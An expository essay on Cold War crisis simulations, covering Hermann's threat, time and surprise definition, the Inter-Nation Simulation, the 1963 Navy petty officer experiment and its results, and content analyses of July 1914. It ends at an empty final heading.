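# Time pressure, surprise and decision quality in Cold War crisis simulations, and what they imply for AI crises

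## What a crisis is and how simulations put players in one

A crisis simulation is an exercise in which people play government leaders and respond to an international emergency written by the organisers. During the Cold War, American universities, research institutes and military agencies ran these exercises for training and to study whether leaders make worse decisions when an event surprises them and they have to hurry. Observing real crises cannot settle this question, because they differ in too many ways at once and no researcher can give one president three days and another three weeks to answer the same threat. A simulation comes close to allowing that comparison. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up this interest in *Simulation for Crisis Management* because it wanted to know how people behave in "stressful, time-sensitive environments" so that it could design better procedures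 for them. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, still recommends the exercises because they force policymakers to make hard choices with imperfect knowledge and limited time. The same question now arises about emergencies involving artificial intelligence, which might give officials minutes or months to respond.

### Hermann's definition

In 1966 Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate subcommittee that the world had gone through forty-seven international political crises since 1961. Scholars wrote detailed histories of such events one at a time, and each was little help with the next crisis. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Charles Hermann, a political scientist at Princeton, partly blamed loose usage, since "crisis" had come to mean any urgent problem. He proposed to use the word only for a situation that threatens high-priority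 goals of the people deciding, limits the time they have to respond before the decision changes, and surprises them.

"Transformed" here means that the situation has changed so much that the choice is no longer the same one, so decision time need not end on a set date. In June 1950, it would have run out once the North Korean army controlled the whole Korean peninsula. In October 1962, it would have run out once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire, because removing them after that would have risked a launch. Surprise means that the decision-makers did not expect the event. Under Hermann's first version of the definition, in a 1963 article that Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management*, an event is a surprise only if the organisation had no plan for it and had also failed to recognise that it could happen.

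All three conditions refer to what the decision-makers perceive, because Hermann reasoned that people act on their own reading of a situation, whether or not it is accurate. In one of his two main cases, President Truman first met his advisers on Korea on Sunday 25 June 1950 and committed ground troops early on Friday 30 June. In the other, President Kennedy first met his on Cuba on Tuesday 16 October 1962 and proclaimed the blockade a week later. The Korean decision took about two days less, but Hermann thought there was some evidence that the men making it felt even shorter of time than the dates suggest. He would have preferred to establish such perceptions through interviews, with memoirs and public statements as the fallback. He also held that the three conditions are partly objective. One can check, for instance, how often similar events had happened before or whether a contingency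 plan existed. The designer of a simulation controls only the situation, and then has to find out whether it made the players feel as intended.

The definition excludes many serious situations, including Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum on Berlin and gradual change, however profound its eventual effect.

Michael Brecher, in a 1979 article that Boin also reprints, dropped surprise from the definition. The Soviet moves over Berlin in 1961 did not surprise the Americans, and Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in May 1967 did not surprise the Israelis, yet both governments came under heavy stress and changed how they made decisions. Brecher also replaced "short" time with "finite" time, since the Berlin crisis lasted three months, and added a high perceived probability of war as a condition. By 1977 Hermann had agreed that a crisis need not involve surprise, though surprise may intensify the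 effects of time pressure. This weakens the definition as a description of all crises, but it matters less for the experiments, where surprise only has to be a condition that a designer can include or leave out.

### The situational cube

Hermann treated threat, time and awareness as scales and made them the three axes of a cube. Each corner is an ideal type of situation, and he predicted a different way of making decisions in each. His examples come mostly from American foreign policy.

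| Type | Threat | Time | Awareness | Decision process Hermann expected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | Surprise | A few top officials decide and bypass normal procedure | Korea, 1950 |
| Innovative | High | Extended | Surprise | Able people search widely and listen to new ideas | End of British aid to Greece and Turkey, 1947 |
| Inertia | Low | Extended | Surprise | Offices discuss the matter and nobody decides | Khrushchev's fall, 1964 |
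| Circumstantial | Low | Short | Surprise | The response depends on whatever else is going on | Hungarian revolt, 1956 |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Anticipation | Officials carry out a ready plan with small changes | Berlin blockade, 1948 |
| Deliberative | High | Extended | Anticipation | Many agencies take positions and bargain hard | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |
| Routinized | Low | Extended | Anticipation | Junior and middle officials follow precedent, or let the matter lie | Admitting Communist China to the UN |
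| Administrative | Low | Short | Anticipation | Middle-level officials act fast, but only if confident | Loss of a U-2 spy plane, 1960 |

Hermann's prediction for the crisis corner rests on a shortage of information. Officials gathered none beforehand because they did not expect the event, and they have no time to gather it now. So they rely on analogies with earlier cases and their existing opinion of whether the other side is friendly or hostile. Quarrels stay muted because everyone feels the need for agreement. Hermann expected the resulting policies to err towards over-reaction or under-reaction, and the people who chose them to stay anxious and spend a lot of effort afterwards looking for support.

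In an innovative situation, which has the same threat and surprise as a crisis but more time, Hermann expected a real search for options. One of his examples began in February 1947, when Britain told American officials that it would stop financing Greece within weeks. The planning that followed led to the Marshall Plan. In his other example, Britain and France had about three months after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. They explored alternatives, including a conference of canal users and a United Nations resolution, before attacking Egypt. The policy failed, but the case still fits Hermann's prediction, which was only that more time would bring more search.

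When officials have anticipated a situation but still have little time, they are likely to decide even faster than in a crisis, because they reach for a plan they already have. General Clay, the American commander in Germany, had proposed an airlift to Berlin by early April 1948. When the Soviets began stopping traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day. But when officials act this quickly, nobody reconsiders the plan's assumptions. American officials had prepared a cover story for the loss of a U-2 over the Soviet Union, assuming that the Soviets would have no good evidence of the plane's mission. They issued it at once in May 1960 and repeated it even after the Soviets announced that they had shot down a spy plane. The assumption proved wrong when the Soviets produced the pilot.

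Hermann presented these statements about decision processes as hypotheses that research might or might not confirm, and wrote that other variables could strengthen or override the three in the cube. The historical cases illustrate the types but don't test them, because Hermann chose the cases himself and knew how each had ended. His boldest hypothesis is that threat, short time and surprise together change decision-making in a way that one or two of them do not. Brecher quotes a 1974 study by Brady that found no second-order interaction effects, meaning no sign that the traits do more in combination than separately, so it gave the typology only qualified support.

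### The Inter-Nation Simulation

Hermann and others tested such ideas with the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues had built at Northwestern University. In this man-machine simulation, people make the decisions and fixed formulas calculate the results. Thorson (1974) notes in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* that the operating rules of such simulations may be partly computer code and partly plain language.

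The players, often students, form small teams, each governing an imaginary nation. One player heads the government while others handle foreign relations or the armed forces. The formulas, rather than a player, represent the public as "validators", the groups whose support keeps a government in office and who want a certain standard of living and level of national security.

Each team begins a period of play with a stock of basic capability, a single number that stands for all the nation's productive resources. It divides this among consumption, arms and investment in further basic capability. What a nation gets from each use is

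*output = share of resources × total resources × generation rate*

and the rates differ between nations, so that, as Coplin (1966), in *Inter-Nation Simulation and Contemporary Theories of International Relations*, notes, some are better placed than others to produce a given good. Suppose a nation has 1,000 units and puts 70 percent into consumption at a rate of 1.4, 20 percent into arms at 1.2 and 10 percent into investment at 1.0. It gets 980 units of consumption, 240 of arms and 100 of new capability. The consumption is gone by the next period. The other two accumulate, less wear: if basic capability wears out at 5 percent a period, the nation starts the next one with 1,000 + 100 − 50 = 1,050 units. Arms wear out much faster, so a team that wants to stay strong has to keep paying.

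While the teams work on their budgets, they also conduct diplomacy. They send each other notes by messenger, make alliances and offer aid. A newspaper prints whatever government releases its editor finds newsworthy. At the end of the period, each team records its final decisions on a form, and the staff use the formulas to calculate the new stocks, the satisfaction of the validators and the chance that the government falls. A team can suppress unhappy validators by spending some of its forces, but if a revolution then breaks out, it is more likely to succeed. The next period starts from these results.

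The simplifications are severe. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) acknowledges that the simulated world has no geography. It also has little history. In a run that Coplin watched in November 1964, a nation resembling an Eastern European state suddenly left the Soviet-style bloc for the American-style one because it gained more by switching. The simulation did not represent the habits and vested interests that would have held a real government back. Thorson, following Hermann, notes that a model may serve one purpose fairly well and fail another badly. The missing geography is probably tolerable in a study of time pressure. Players who abandon allies more easily than governments do are a bigger worry in a study of loyalty or escalation.

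### Free-form games

A free-form game relies on umpires' judgment instead of formulas. Its designers write a scenario, usually a few pages long, that describes how the world gets from the present to the brink of a confrontation. They give it to two or more teams, each playing a government. Each team discusses the situation, agrees on a move and writes it down. The move can be anything a government could attempt, such as a secret offer, a speech or a naval blockade. The umpires, called the control team, judge whether the move is feasible, decide what results from it and play every country that has no team of its own. They then send out an updated scenario, set the clock forward and ask for the next move.

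This lets the game include the geography and politics that the Inter-Nation Simulation leaves out, and it suits players who know the real subject. It also makes the umpires' opinions part of the result. A blockade works in the game if the umpires think it would, so changing the umpires may be enough to change the outcome. Many organisers accept this because they want ideas more than measurements. Tufts University's *SIMULEX 2020 Procedures* lists pooling expertise and anticipating future security problems among the uses of political-military simulation. Some organisers did try to measure. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared the decisions in three games at the RAND Corporation with those in real crises.

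### Making time short and events surprising

Game time and clock time run at different speeds. In the usual form of the Inter-Nation Simulation, a period lasts roughly an hour and represents about a year. At that scale a day lasts about ten seconds, and a week of deliberation like Kennedy's in the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a minute. That is too short for a team to discuss anything, so a designer who wants a crisis has to suspend the scale and set a deadline in real minutes. In a free-form game, the control team does the same by deciding how long the teams may talk and how far the calendar jumps between moves.

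The pressure players feel depends on the size of the task as well as the deadline. Brecher, in the article in Boin's collection, makes this distinction between "crisis time" and clock time. Forty-eight hours is ample for a problem that takes twenty-four to resolve but too little for one that takes ninety-six. A designer can therefore increase the pressure by bringing the deadline forward or by giving the team more to read and settle before it arrives. The deadline also needs a consequence inside the game, such as an attack that lands or an offer that lapses. Otherwise players are only working fast, and missing the deadline does not transform the decision in Hermann's sense.

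Simulation staff create surprise by breaking an expectation that earlier play has built up. They can let several quiet periods pass and then deliver an event unlike anything before it. To make the same event expected, they can plant warnings or have something similar happen earlier. A small-group experiment that Hermann described in 1963 used a cruder method. Groups played a game under time limits, and for half of them the experimenters changed the scoring rules midway without notice, which put a high score out of reach. Those groups showed markedly more verbal antagonism than the others. But the change brought surprise, the threat of failure and an unsolvable task all at once, so the antagonism cannot be attributed to any one of them. An experimenter has to vary threat, time and surprise independently to separate their effects, as Hermann later did.

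### Measuring the quality of a decision

A decision can turn out well by luck, and the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whom Brecher quotes, saw no dependable way to judge objectively whether a decision had succeeded. They proposed to examine "the quality of the procedures used by the decision maker" instead. Most research on crisis decisions has taken this approach, and the usual measures follow the steps of a decision. Researchers look at how many distinct alternatives the group discussed and whether it weighed them or just named them. They also look at how much information the group asked for, whether it took in the unwelcome part, how many people took part and of what rank, and whether the action it chose served the goals it had set itself.

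Observers can count several of these from messages, transcripts and questionnaires, and some have counterparts outside the laboratory. Hermann's 1963 article cites interviews in a government department showing that officials consulted fewer people on a problem as time pressure rose. This is clearly a change in process, but it is harder to say whether quality suffered, since a smaller group may exclude a needed expert or only people with nothing to add. Likewise, a long list of alternatives can include several that nobody took seriously.

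Consistency with goals comes closest to what most people mean by a good decision, but it is the hardest quality to score. The Inter-Nation Simulation makes scoring easier by building in some of the goals. Every government needs the support of its validators, and formulas calculate how satisfied they are. Teams in a free-form game may never write down their goals, which leaves an analyst to infer them from the discussion. A team that revises its goals halfway through, perhaps for good reason, will also look inconsistent.

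## Hermann's experiment with threat, time and surprise

In the autumn of 1963, 325 petty officers of the US Navy played the Inter-Nation Simulation at the Great Lakes training centre in Illinois. Charles Hermann varied threat, decision time and surprise in their games. He reported the results in April 1965 to Project Michelson, a Navy research programme on deterrence. Hermann's *Publications* lists the book that followed in 1969, *Crises in Foreign Policy*, and a 1972 volume containing his chapter on the three variables.

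Hermann wanted to explain why some crises end in military action and others do not. In *Kirjallisuuden tarkastelua*, a Finnish review of the book, Vilho Harle points out that of its two opening cases, Korea and Cuba, only Korea ended in war. This question is why sixteen of Hermann's twenty-six hypotheses are about action. Four predict what kinds of action a government will take in a crisis, and twelve predict what will make it more or less likely to act at all. The last ten are about how the government decides.

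### The runs and the players

Nobayashi's *国際危機研究の枠組* ("A framework for research on international crises") describes the experiment's set-up and lists every hypothesis with its result. The experiment had eleven runs of seven periods each. About thirty men took part in each run, enough for six governments of five. Hermann introduced the crisis in the last period, when the teams had a history with one another and some idea of what to expect.

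Hermann also tried to organise each government into two pairs. His instructions encouraged the head of government to work with the man in charge of domestic affairs, and the man in charge of foreign relations to work with the man in charge of the armed forces. Judging by the number of written messages, only the first pair formed. Most messages went to or from the head of government, although Hermann had wanted the pairs to communicate side by side.

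Hermann drew his evidence from the players' written messages, recordings of their meetings and questionnaires they filled in after a period of play. Harle adds that Hermann also used observation and interviews, and praises how carefully he planned the runs. Hermann later wrote that experimental data also supported his view that threat, time and surprise are partly objective features of a situation.

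An invented example shows what players might face in a crisis. The nation described earlier, with 1,000 units of basic capability, puts 70 percent of them into consumption and gets 980 units from it. Its neighbour has traded with it peacefully for six periods. In the seventh, a messenger brings a note in which the neighbour threatens to attack in fifteen minutes unless the team hands over 200 units of basic capability. With 800 units left, the same 70 percent share would produce only 784 units of consumption, and unhappy validators might bring the government down. To keep consumption at 980, the team would have to put 87.5 percent of its remaining capability into it, leaving 100 units for arms and investment instead of 300.

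The five men have to work out whether the neighbour is serious, think of possible replies and choose one. The man responsible for the armed forces may want to strike first while his colleague in foreign relations drafts a note to an ally. The researchers can count how many of the five take part in the choice, how many different replies they discuss and how many messages they send to each other and abroad. On the questionnaire, each man rates how hostile he thought the neighbour was and how confident he is that the reply will work.

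Small changes to the note move this event to other corners of Hermann's cube. If the neighbour allows two hours, the threat and surprise remain but most of the time pressure goes, and the situation becomes what Hermann calls "innovative". If the neighbour had already made the same threat two periods earlier, the team expects it and the situation is "reflexive". If the neighbour wants only 10 units, the team stands to lose about 1 percent of its consumption, so the threat is small, though the surprise and short deadline remain.

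### What the players did in crises

Hermann tested the hypotheses for statistical significance. Thirteen passed and ten did not. For the other three, his data sources conflicted, as when the messages supported a prediction and the questionnaires did not. The table gives the fourteen results on the kinds of action governments took and how they decided. Each row compares crises with other situations.

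| What Hermann measured | What he expected in a crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking any action | More likely | Inconsistent |
| Hostile action towards whoever caused the situation | More likely | Confirmed |
| Exploratory action towards them | More likely | Confirmed |
| Cooperative action towards them | Less likely | Confirmed |
| Number of people exercising authority | Fewer | Confirmed |
| Agreement on which national goals are affected | More frequent | Confirmed |
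| Priority given to the most affected goal | Higher | Not confirmed |
| Search for information to define the situation | Less | Not confirmed |
| Search for distinct alternatives | Less | Inconsistent |
| Number of alternatives identified | Fewer | Inconsistent |
| Confidence that the decision will protect the goal | Lower | Confirmed |
| Search for support for the decision | More | Confirmed |
| Communication within the government | More | Confirmed |
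| Communication with other nations | More | Not confirmed |

In a crisis, fewer men made the decision, but the government exchanged more messages overall. The players agreed more often on which goals were at stake, but they had less confidence in their decisions and looked harder for support. According to Harle, players in a crisis felt they had to do something and were pessimistic about whether it would work. He thought this combination might describe a crisis better than Hermann's three conditions do.

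The loss of confidence may help explain the search for support. Nobayashi notes that Hermann drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and try to reduce that discomfort. A player who has committed his government to a reply he doubts has a good reason to look for people who agree with it.

The results on search matter most for the quality of decisions, and they are the weakest in the table. Hermann had expected people in a crisis to look for less information and consider fewer alternatives. He could not confirm the first, and the evidence on the second was mixed. By contrast, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), who reviewed more than a hundred studies for the Office of Naval Research in *Crisis Management*, judged it well established that people consider fewer alternatives the more time pressure they perceive.

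One possible explanation is that threat and time pressure affect search in opposite ways. Hermann expected a high threat to motivate search, and he expected officials in an innovative situation to have enough time to carry it out. In a crisis, the same threat motivates people to search, but the deadline leaves them too little time. If the two effects are about equally strong, comparing crises with all other situations will show little change in search, even if time pressure alone narrows it a good deal.

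Teams may also have looked elsewhere for information. They were more likely to take exploratory action towards whoever had caused the situation, for instance by sounding out a rival's intentions before committing themselves. Harle's summary of the crisis model that Hermann built from the study includes more information-gathering among the outcomes, along with more hostility and less cooperation, so it is hard to argue that the players simply stopped looking.

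Harle also describes a second model, of crisis decision-making, in which communication rises both within the government and with the outside world. The test supported only the rise within the government. This matters because a government that communicates more internally but no more with its opponent may grow more confident in a mistaken view of what the opponent wants.

The result on agreement is also narrow. Hermann's players agreed more often about which goals the situation affected. Shapiro and Gilbert report that conflict within decision-making groups increases in crises, and that groups with more time reach more agreement on their final choice. These findings are compatible with Hermann's, because people who agree on which goals are affected can still argue about what to do.

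### What tipped a crisis towards action

Hermann had expected governments to be more likely to act in a crisis, but his sources of data again disagreed. He got clearer results when he looked at how the players saw the situation. They were more likely to act in a crisis than in other situations if they thought the source of the situation was hostile, and less likely if they thought it was friendly. They were also more likely to act if they thought their nation's survival was in danger, or if the threatened goal had mattered a great deal to them beforehand. This fits Hermann's argument that officials who have no time to gather new information rely on what they already think of the other side.

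Hermann confirmed his prediction that a government in a crisis is more likely to act if it believes the other side caused the situation on purpose. He also predicted that it would be less likely to act if it believed the situation was an accident, but he could not confirm that. Such a belief may still have an effect, but the experiment does not support the hope that a government in a crisis will hold back because it thinks the other side has made a mistake.

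Ambiguity also failed to hold the players back as expected, and players whose nations had more capabilities than others were not reliably readier to act. Nobayashi connects the second result with research on July 1914, which found that leaders who thought their country weaker than its opponents still went to war.

Four more hypotheses were about obstacles to action. A government may ordinarily delay if it has searched little for proposals, considered few of them, quarrelled over them or left the matter to very few people. Hermann expected each of these to be less of an obstacle in a crisis, but he could not confirm any of the four hypotheses. This is mildly reassuring, because he found no sign that crises remove the usual checks on hasty action.

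Nobayashi thinks Hermann's results cast doubt on the view, which he takes from a 1941 article by Theodore Abel, that governments never decide on war from emotional or irrational motives. He cites the hypotheses on the search for alternatives, the number of alternatives and confidence. But the data on the first two were inconsistent, and low confidence can be rational when nobody knows what will work. The experiment gives better evidence that perceptions of hostility affect decisions than that crises make people irrational.

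Some of the twenty-six tests might have come out positive by luck. If every hypothesis were false and each test had a 5 percent chance of passing anyway, about 1.3 would pass on average. Thirteen is far too many to attribute to luck. However, the thirteen results aren't independent, because the hypotheses overlap. For example, a team that decides to attack counts towards hostile action and away from cooperation, so these two results are partly the same observation.

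### Which of the three conditions mattered

None of the results so far isolates time pressure, because each compares crises with situations that lack at least one of the three conditions. When fewer people make the decision in a crisis, the reason could be time pressure, threat or surprise.

Hermann also tested his definition of crisis as a whole, by asking whether the three conditions together produce a different kind of decision-making from any one or two of them. The answer, as Nobayashi reports it, is that high threat was indispensable and one of the other two conditions was enough to go with it. Three of the eight types of situation therefore stood apart from the remaining five:

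| | Short time, surprise | Short time, anticipation | Extended time, surprise | Extended time, anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threat | Stands apart | Stands apart | Stands apart | With the rest |
| Low threat | With the rest | With the rest | With the rest | With the rest |

In logical terms, Hermann had proposed

*crisis decision-making = high threat AND short time AND surprise*

and the players' behaviour fitted a looser rule:

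*crisis decision-making = high threat AND (short time OR surprise)*

The top row of the table shows the separate effects of time and surprise. When players expected a high threat and had plenty of time to deal with it, they made decisions much as they did in low-threat situations. Either shortening the time or making the threat a surprise was enough on its own to change this. When the threat was low, short time and surprise had no comparable effect, even together, so a tight deadline over something unimportant did not produce crisis behaviour.

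This result partly contradicts Hermann's boldest idea, that all three conditions together have an effect that two do not. It agrees with Brady's later finding that the traits of a crisis do no more in combination than separately. It also casts some doubt on the cube, because Hermann had expected innovative situations to produce a much wider search for ideas than crises do, yet both fell in the group that stood apart from the rest. The two may still have differed in ways that this broad comparison does not show. For example, short time may have kept people from searching while surprise made them suspicious, and either effect would have been enough to set a situation apart.

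### Stress among the players

Readers may doubt that a game can put anybody under real pressure. In *Testing a Model of Psychological Stress* (1966), Margaret Hermann, a psychologist and Charles Hermann's wife and co-author, studied the feelings of players in a very similar Navy simulation. She used the records of 163 petty officers, each instructed to help his government achieve certain goals. She introduced six situations that threatened those goals, with different intensities and decision times. Players rated how much they cared about the goals before each situation and recorded their feelings after it. She measured coping by how much each man took part in the response.

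She took her three hypotheses from the psychologist Richard Lazarus and his associates. The first was that people who care more about a goal are quicker to see it as threatened. The second was that, among people who see a goal as threatened, those who care more about it feel worse. The third was that people who feel worse make more effort to cope. The results supported the first and third hypotheses but not the second. How bad the men felt seemed to depend on the characteristics of the threat rather than on how much they had cared about the goal beforehand.

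This is useful to anyone who designs such experiments, because organisers can raise or lower stress by changing the event, even when players differ in their commitment to the game. It also suggests that moderate stress does not make people give up, since the men who felt worse took a larger part in the response. Their greater participation does not show that they used good judgment, though.

Margaret Hermann also found that players with stronger negative feelings tended to see the threat as spreading to other goals and to care more about the threatened goal afterwards. Charles Hermann, however, could not confirm that governments give the most affected goal a higher priority in a crisis. The two results need not conflict, because he compared kinds of situation while she compared levels of feeling. A crisis may upset some players much more than others, and if only those players come to value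 the goal more, an average over the whole group could easily miss the change.

Her analysis covered only situations that a player saw as threatening one of his goals and that aroused negative feeling, whether high, moderate or low. Its findings therefore apply to people who have recognised a threat, not to a government that overlooks a danger or regards it as someone else's problem.

### How far the results carry over

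Petty officers have more experience of responsibility than most students, but they did not make foreign policy. They were also used to deferring to whoever was in charge, which may partly explain why fewer of them exercised authority in a crisis. The teams' organisation also encouraged this deference, since messages already flowed mainly to and from the head of government before any crisis began. Each government had only five members, so the number exercising authority could not fall very far.

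Outside evidence nevertheless supports the finding that authority contracts in a crisis. Nobayashi notes that a handful of people around the president made the American decisions on both Korea and Cuba, and interviews that Hermann cited in 1963 showed officials consulting fewer people as time pressure rose. Thorson explains that Hermann called this sort of match "hypothesis validity", meaning that if two things are related in a certain way in the world, their counterparts in a good simulation should be related in the same way. The contraction of authority does well by this test, but the result on accidents has no such outside check.

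The imaginary nations are a more serious problem for the results on hostility. Harle reviews Hermann's book together with a 1969 article by Hayward Alker and Ronald Brunner, who compared three simulations that started from the same hypothetical event, a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. In a political-military exercise, where senior officials played real countries, the explosion led to nuclear war between East and West. In the Inter-Nation Simulation and a simulation run entirely by computer, there was no obvious threat of war. Alker and Brunner thought that the sharper definition of the problem in the political-military exercise had helped drive events forward. The exercise differed from the others in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. But it suggests that players may behave more mildly as leaders of an invented nation than as leaders of the United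 States.

Players also affect one another. If one government in a run is aggressive, its neighbours will become more suspicious, and their answers will resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with threat, time or surprise. The 325 men are then worth fewer than 325 independent observations. A standard formula for the effective sample is

*n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

where *n* is the number of people, *m* the number in each group and *r* the correlation between people in the same group. With 325 men in runs of 29.5 on average, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 84, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to about 34. If everyone in a run behaved alike, it would be 11. The correlation among Hermann's players could have been anywhere in this range, and it probably differed from one measure to another. For choices that a whole government makes, such as whether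 to attack, the number of separate decisions matters more than the number of men.

Hermann thought a good simulation should give similar results when repeated under the same conditions. Thorson objects that history itself may be partly a matter of chance, so a simulation that always came out the same way could be a poor model of it. The objection is fair, but the more the results vary by chance, the more runs an experimenter needs to detect the effect of a deadline, and eleven runs is a small number.

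The timing of the crisis is another difficulty. If players know that the seventh period is the last, some may take risks they would have avoided earlier, because they won't have to face the consequences. This end-of-game effect would have nothing to do with the time available to think. It would distort the comparison between the crisis and the less critical situations if the latter came earlier in the run, and would matter less if both came at the end.

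Harle was impressed by the experiment but not by how Hermann connected it to other research. He wanted better reasons for the choice of hypotheses and a comparison of the results with other crisis studies, including simulations. Nobayashi objected that Hermann examined how crises affect the process of deciding but not how the process affects the outcome, so we cannot learn from it which kinds of group handle a crisis well. This is probably the largest gap for judging decision quality. We learn that fewer people decided and that they had less confidence, but not whether their decisions were worse.

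Thorson concluded in 1974 that nobody had established the validity of the Inter-Nation Simulation well enough for governments to rely on it heavily when making policy. The same caution seems right for Hermann's results, which are better evidence about which conditions are worth studying than about what a real cabinet would do.

### Brecher's objection

Michael Brecher's definition of a crisis leaves out surprise and requires only that time be finite, not short. Hermann's data support him on surprise. Players who faced a high threat and a short deadline behaved differently from those in ordinary situations, even when they had expected the event. A definition that requires surprise would exclude these cases. By 1977 Hermann had accepted that a crisis need not involve surprise, as his own experiment had already suggested.

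The data support Brecher less well on time. High threat with extended time did produce unusual decision-making, but only when the threat came as a surprise. When players facing a high threat had both time and warning, their decisions resembled those of the low-threat group. The experiment therefore supports dropping either short time or surprise from the definition of a crisis, but not both, and Brecher's definition relaxes both. His own best example, the three-month Berlin crisis of 1961, belongs in the "deliberative" corner of Hermann's cube, the high-threat corner with both time and warning.

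Brecher could reply that the experiment left out the high probability of war that, in his view, made Berlin a crisis. Hermann did not vary that probability separately from threat, and a high threat in the simulation might be the loss of an important goal without any prospect of destruction. One of Hermann's own results gives this objection some support, since players in a crisis were more likely to act the more they thought their nation's survival was at stake. A long, expected threat of nuclear war may well change how governments decide, even if a lesser threat that is just as long and expected does not.

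"Extended" time also means something different in a game than in a real crisis. Even the longest deadline fell within the run, and the players could not lose sleep for weeks, face hostile newspapers or watch their allies waver. Three months of that strain might have an effect that an afternoon at Great Lakes could not reproduce.

Thomas Halper, whom Nobayashi quotes, argued that officials can fall into crisis-like decision-making without being surprised if they feel trapped or feel that earlier decisions compel them to act. This would fit Berlin, where the United States had committed itself to the western half of the city long before 1961. Nobayashi thought researchers should compare how strongly surprise and entrapment affect decisions, but he was wary of adding too many conditions to the model because the complexity could make it less useful. Hermann could have tested entrapment with his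 design by having some teams publicly promise to defend an ally and others not, since a team that has made the promise has fewer ways out when someone attacks that ally.

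## Replaying July 1914

Hermann's petty officers governed imaginary countries, so researchers could not compare their behavior with that of real leaders in the same situation. The crisis of July 1914 allows that comparison because its documentary record is unusually full. Zinnes (1966), in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data*, explains that the new governments of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia published their predecessors' papers after the war to discredit them. Britain and France then looked as if they had something to hide, and they soon published most of their own papers. The main gaps are the Serbian documents, of which researchers have almost none, and some British files that a fifty-year rule still kept closed when the work began.

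In the early 1960s researchers used this record in two ways. To test general claims about stress, a group at Stanford counted the leaders' written statements about time, hostility and their own options. At Northwestern, Charles and Margaret Hermann had students play a disguised version of the crisis, because they wanted to learn how to judge whether a simulation resembles the real world. The US Naval Ordnance Test Station in California paid for both projects.

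### The crisis day by day

The dates below come mostly from Zagare (2009), in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, and from the chronology in Hermann and Hermann.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | An assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
| First week of July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline |
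| 24 July | Russian ministers agree in principle to mobilise part of their forces if Austria marches, and decide to ask Vienna for more time |
| 25 July | The Tsar approves, and Serbia rejects the most humiliating of the Austrian terms |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Austrian gunboats shell Belgrade; Russia orders general mobilisation, then cancels it |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation again; France alerts troops on the German border |
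| 31 July | Austria-Hungary begins general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain enters the war |

The great powers had almost five weeks to avert war after the assassination, but only nine days after the ultimatum, and they took most of the military steps in the last four. Zagare points out that as late as 27 July no government had made an irrevocable choice.

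Whether this was a crisis in Hermann's sense depends on the government. Austria-Hungary's leaders had spent weeks preparing their ultimatum and chose the day to deliver it, so they faced a high threat but no surprise and, at first, little time pressure. The Russians learned the terms on 24 July, a day before the deadline. In London, the senior Foreign Office official Arthur Nicolson had written that he expected "the storm will blow over", and Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, went to bed with much the same feeling. Even the Kaiser thought on 28 July that Austria-Hungary had won a moral victory and no longer had a reason to fight. The same events would therefore occupy different corners of the situational cube for different governments, which makes 1914 awkward as a single example of decisions under surprise.

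### What the leaders wrote about time

Because it is easy to find quotations from 1914 that illustrate ideas about stress and time, Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, wanted a method that would keep him from picking his evidence. He predicted that as stress increased, leaders would give time more weight in their decisions and would think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also studied how they saw the options open to their own country, their allies and their enemies, and how the flow of messages between them changed.

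Holsti used content analysis. Coders followed fixed rules to mark passages in which a leader treated time as a factor in a decision, and did the same for statements about options. Where he reports agreement between coders, the figure is 0.87, with 1 being perfect agreement.

The number of documents grew enormously towards the end of the crisis, so simple counts of almost anything in them would have risen in the last days. To correct for this, the Stanford group divided the six weeks into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation, so the late periods cover far fewer days than the early ones. Holsti then ranked the periods by how often leaders mentioned time, adjusted for volume, and compared those from 29 July to 4 August with those from 27 June to 28 July.

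He used the Mann-Whitney test, which needs only the ranking. The test compares each early period with each late one and counts the pairs in which leaders mentioned time *less* often in the late period. A low count, called *U*, means that concern with time was concentrated at the end. If seven periods are early and five are late, there are 35 pairs and 792 ways to distribute the early and late periods through the ranking. Only one of these gives *U* = 0. Twenty-nine, or 3.7 percent, give a *U* of 6 or less, so a researcher using the usual 5 percent standard would treat any value up to 6 as statistically significant.

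Holsti thought the 1914 papers supported the hypotheses well enough to ask how often other crises would look like this one. He wrote that if "1914-like results" appeared in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject the hypotheses, but a government with nuclear weapons could take little comfort from that. He and his colleagues already had a study of the Cuban missile crisis in press.

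The test has two weaknesses as evidence about time pressure. First, consecutive periods are not independent, since officials on Thursday are still answering Wednesday's telegrams, so the twelve periods amount to fewer than twelve independent observations. Second, much besides stress changed around 29 July. Austria had started shelling Belgrade and Russia had started to mobilise, and anyone writing about mobilisation has to mention dates. The comparison can show that leaders became preoccupied with time late in the crisis, but not what caused it.

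Leaders could also feel short of time either because they thought their position would worsen over the years or because they had to decide within hours. Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, said that war would have been a game with open cards in 1908–09, that the chances had still favoured his side in 1912–13, and that it was now "a sheer gamble". Hoyos, an Austrian diplomat, likewise believed that time was working against the monarchy. This long-term worry is a reason to start a war early, but it leaves ample time to deliberate, unlike an ultimatum that must be answered by midnight. Holsti's hypothesis about the immediate and the distant future distinguishes the two kinds of pressure, but the broader hypothesis about time as a factor in decisions does not.

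### "You can still stop this"

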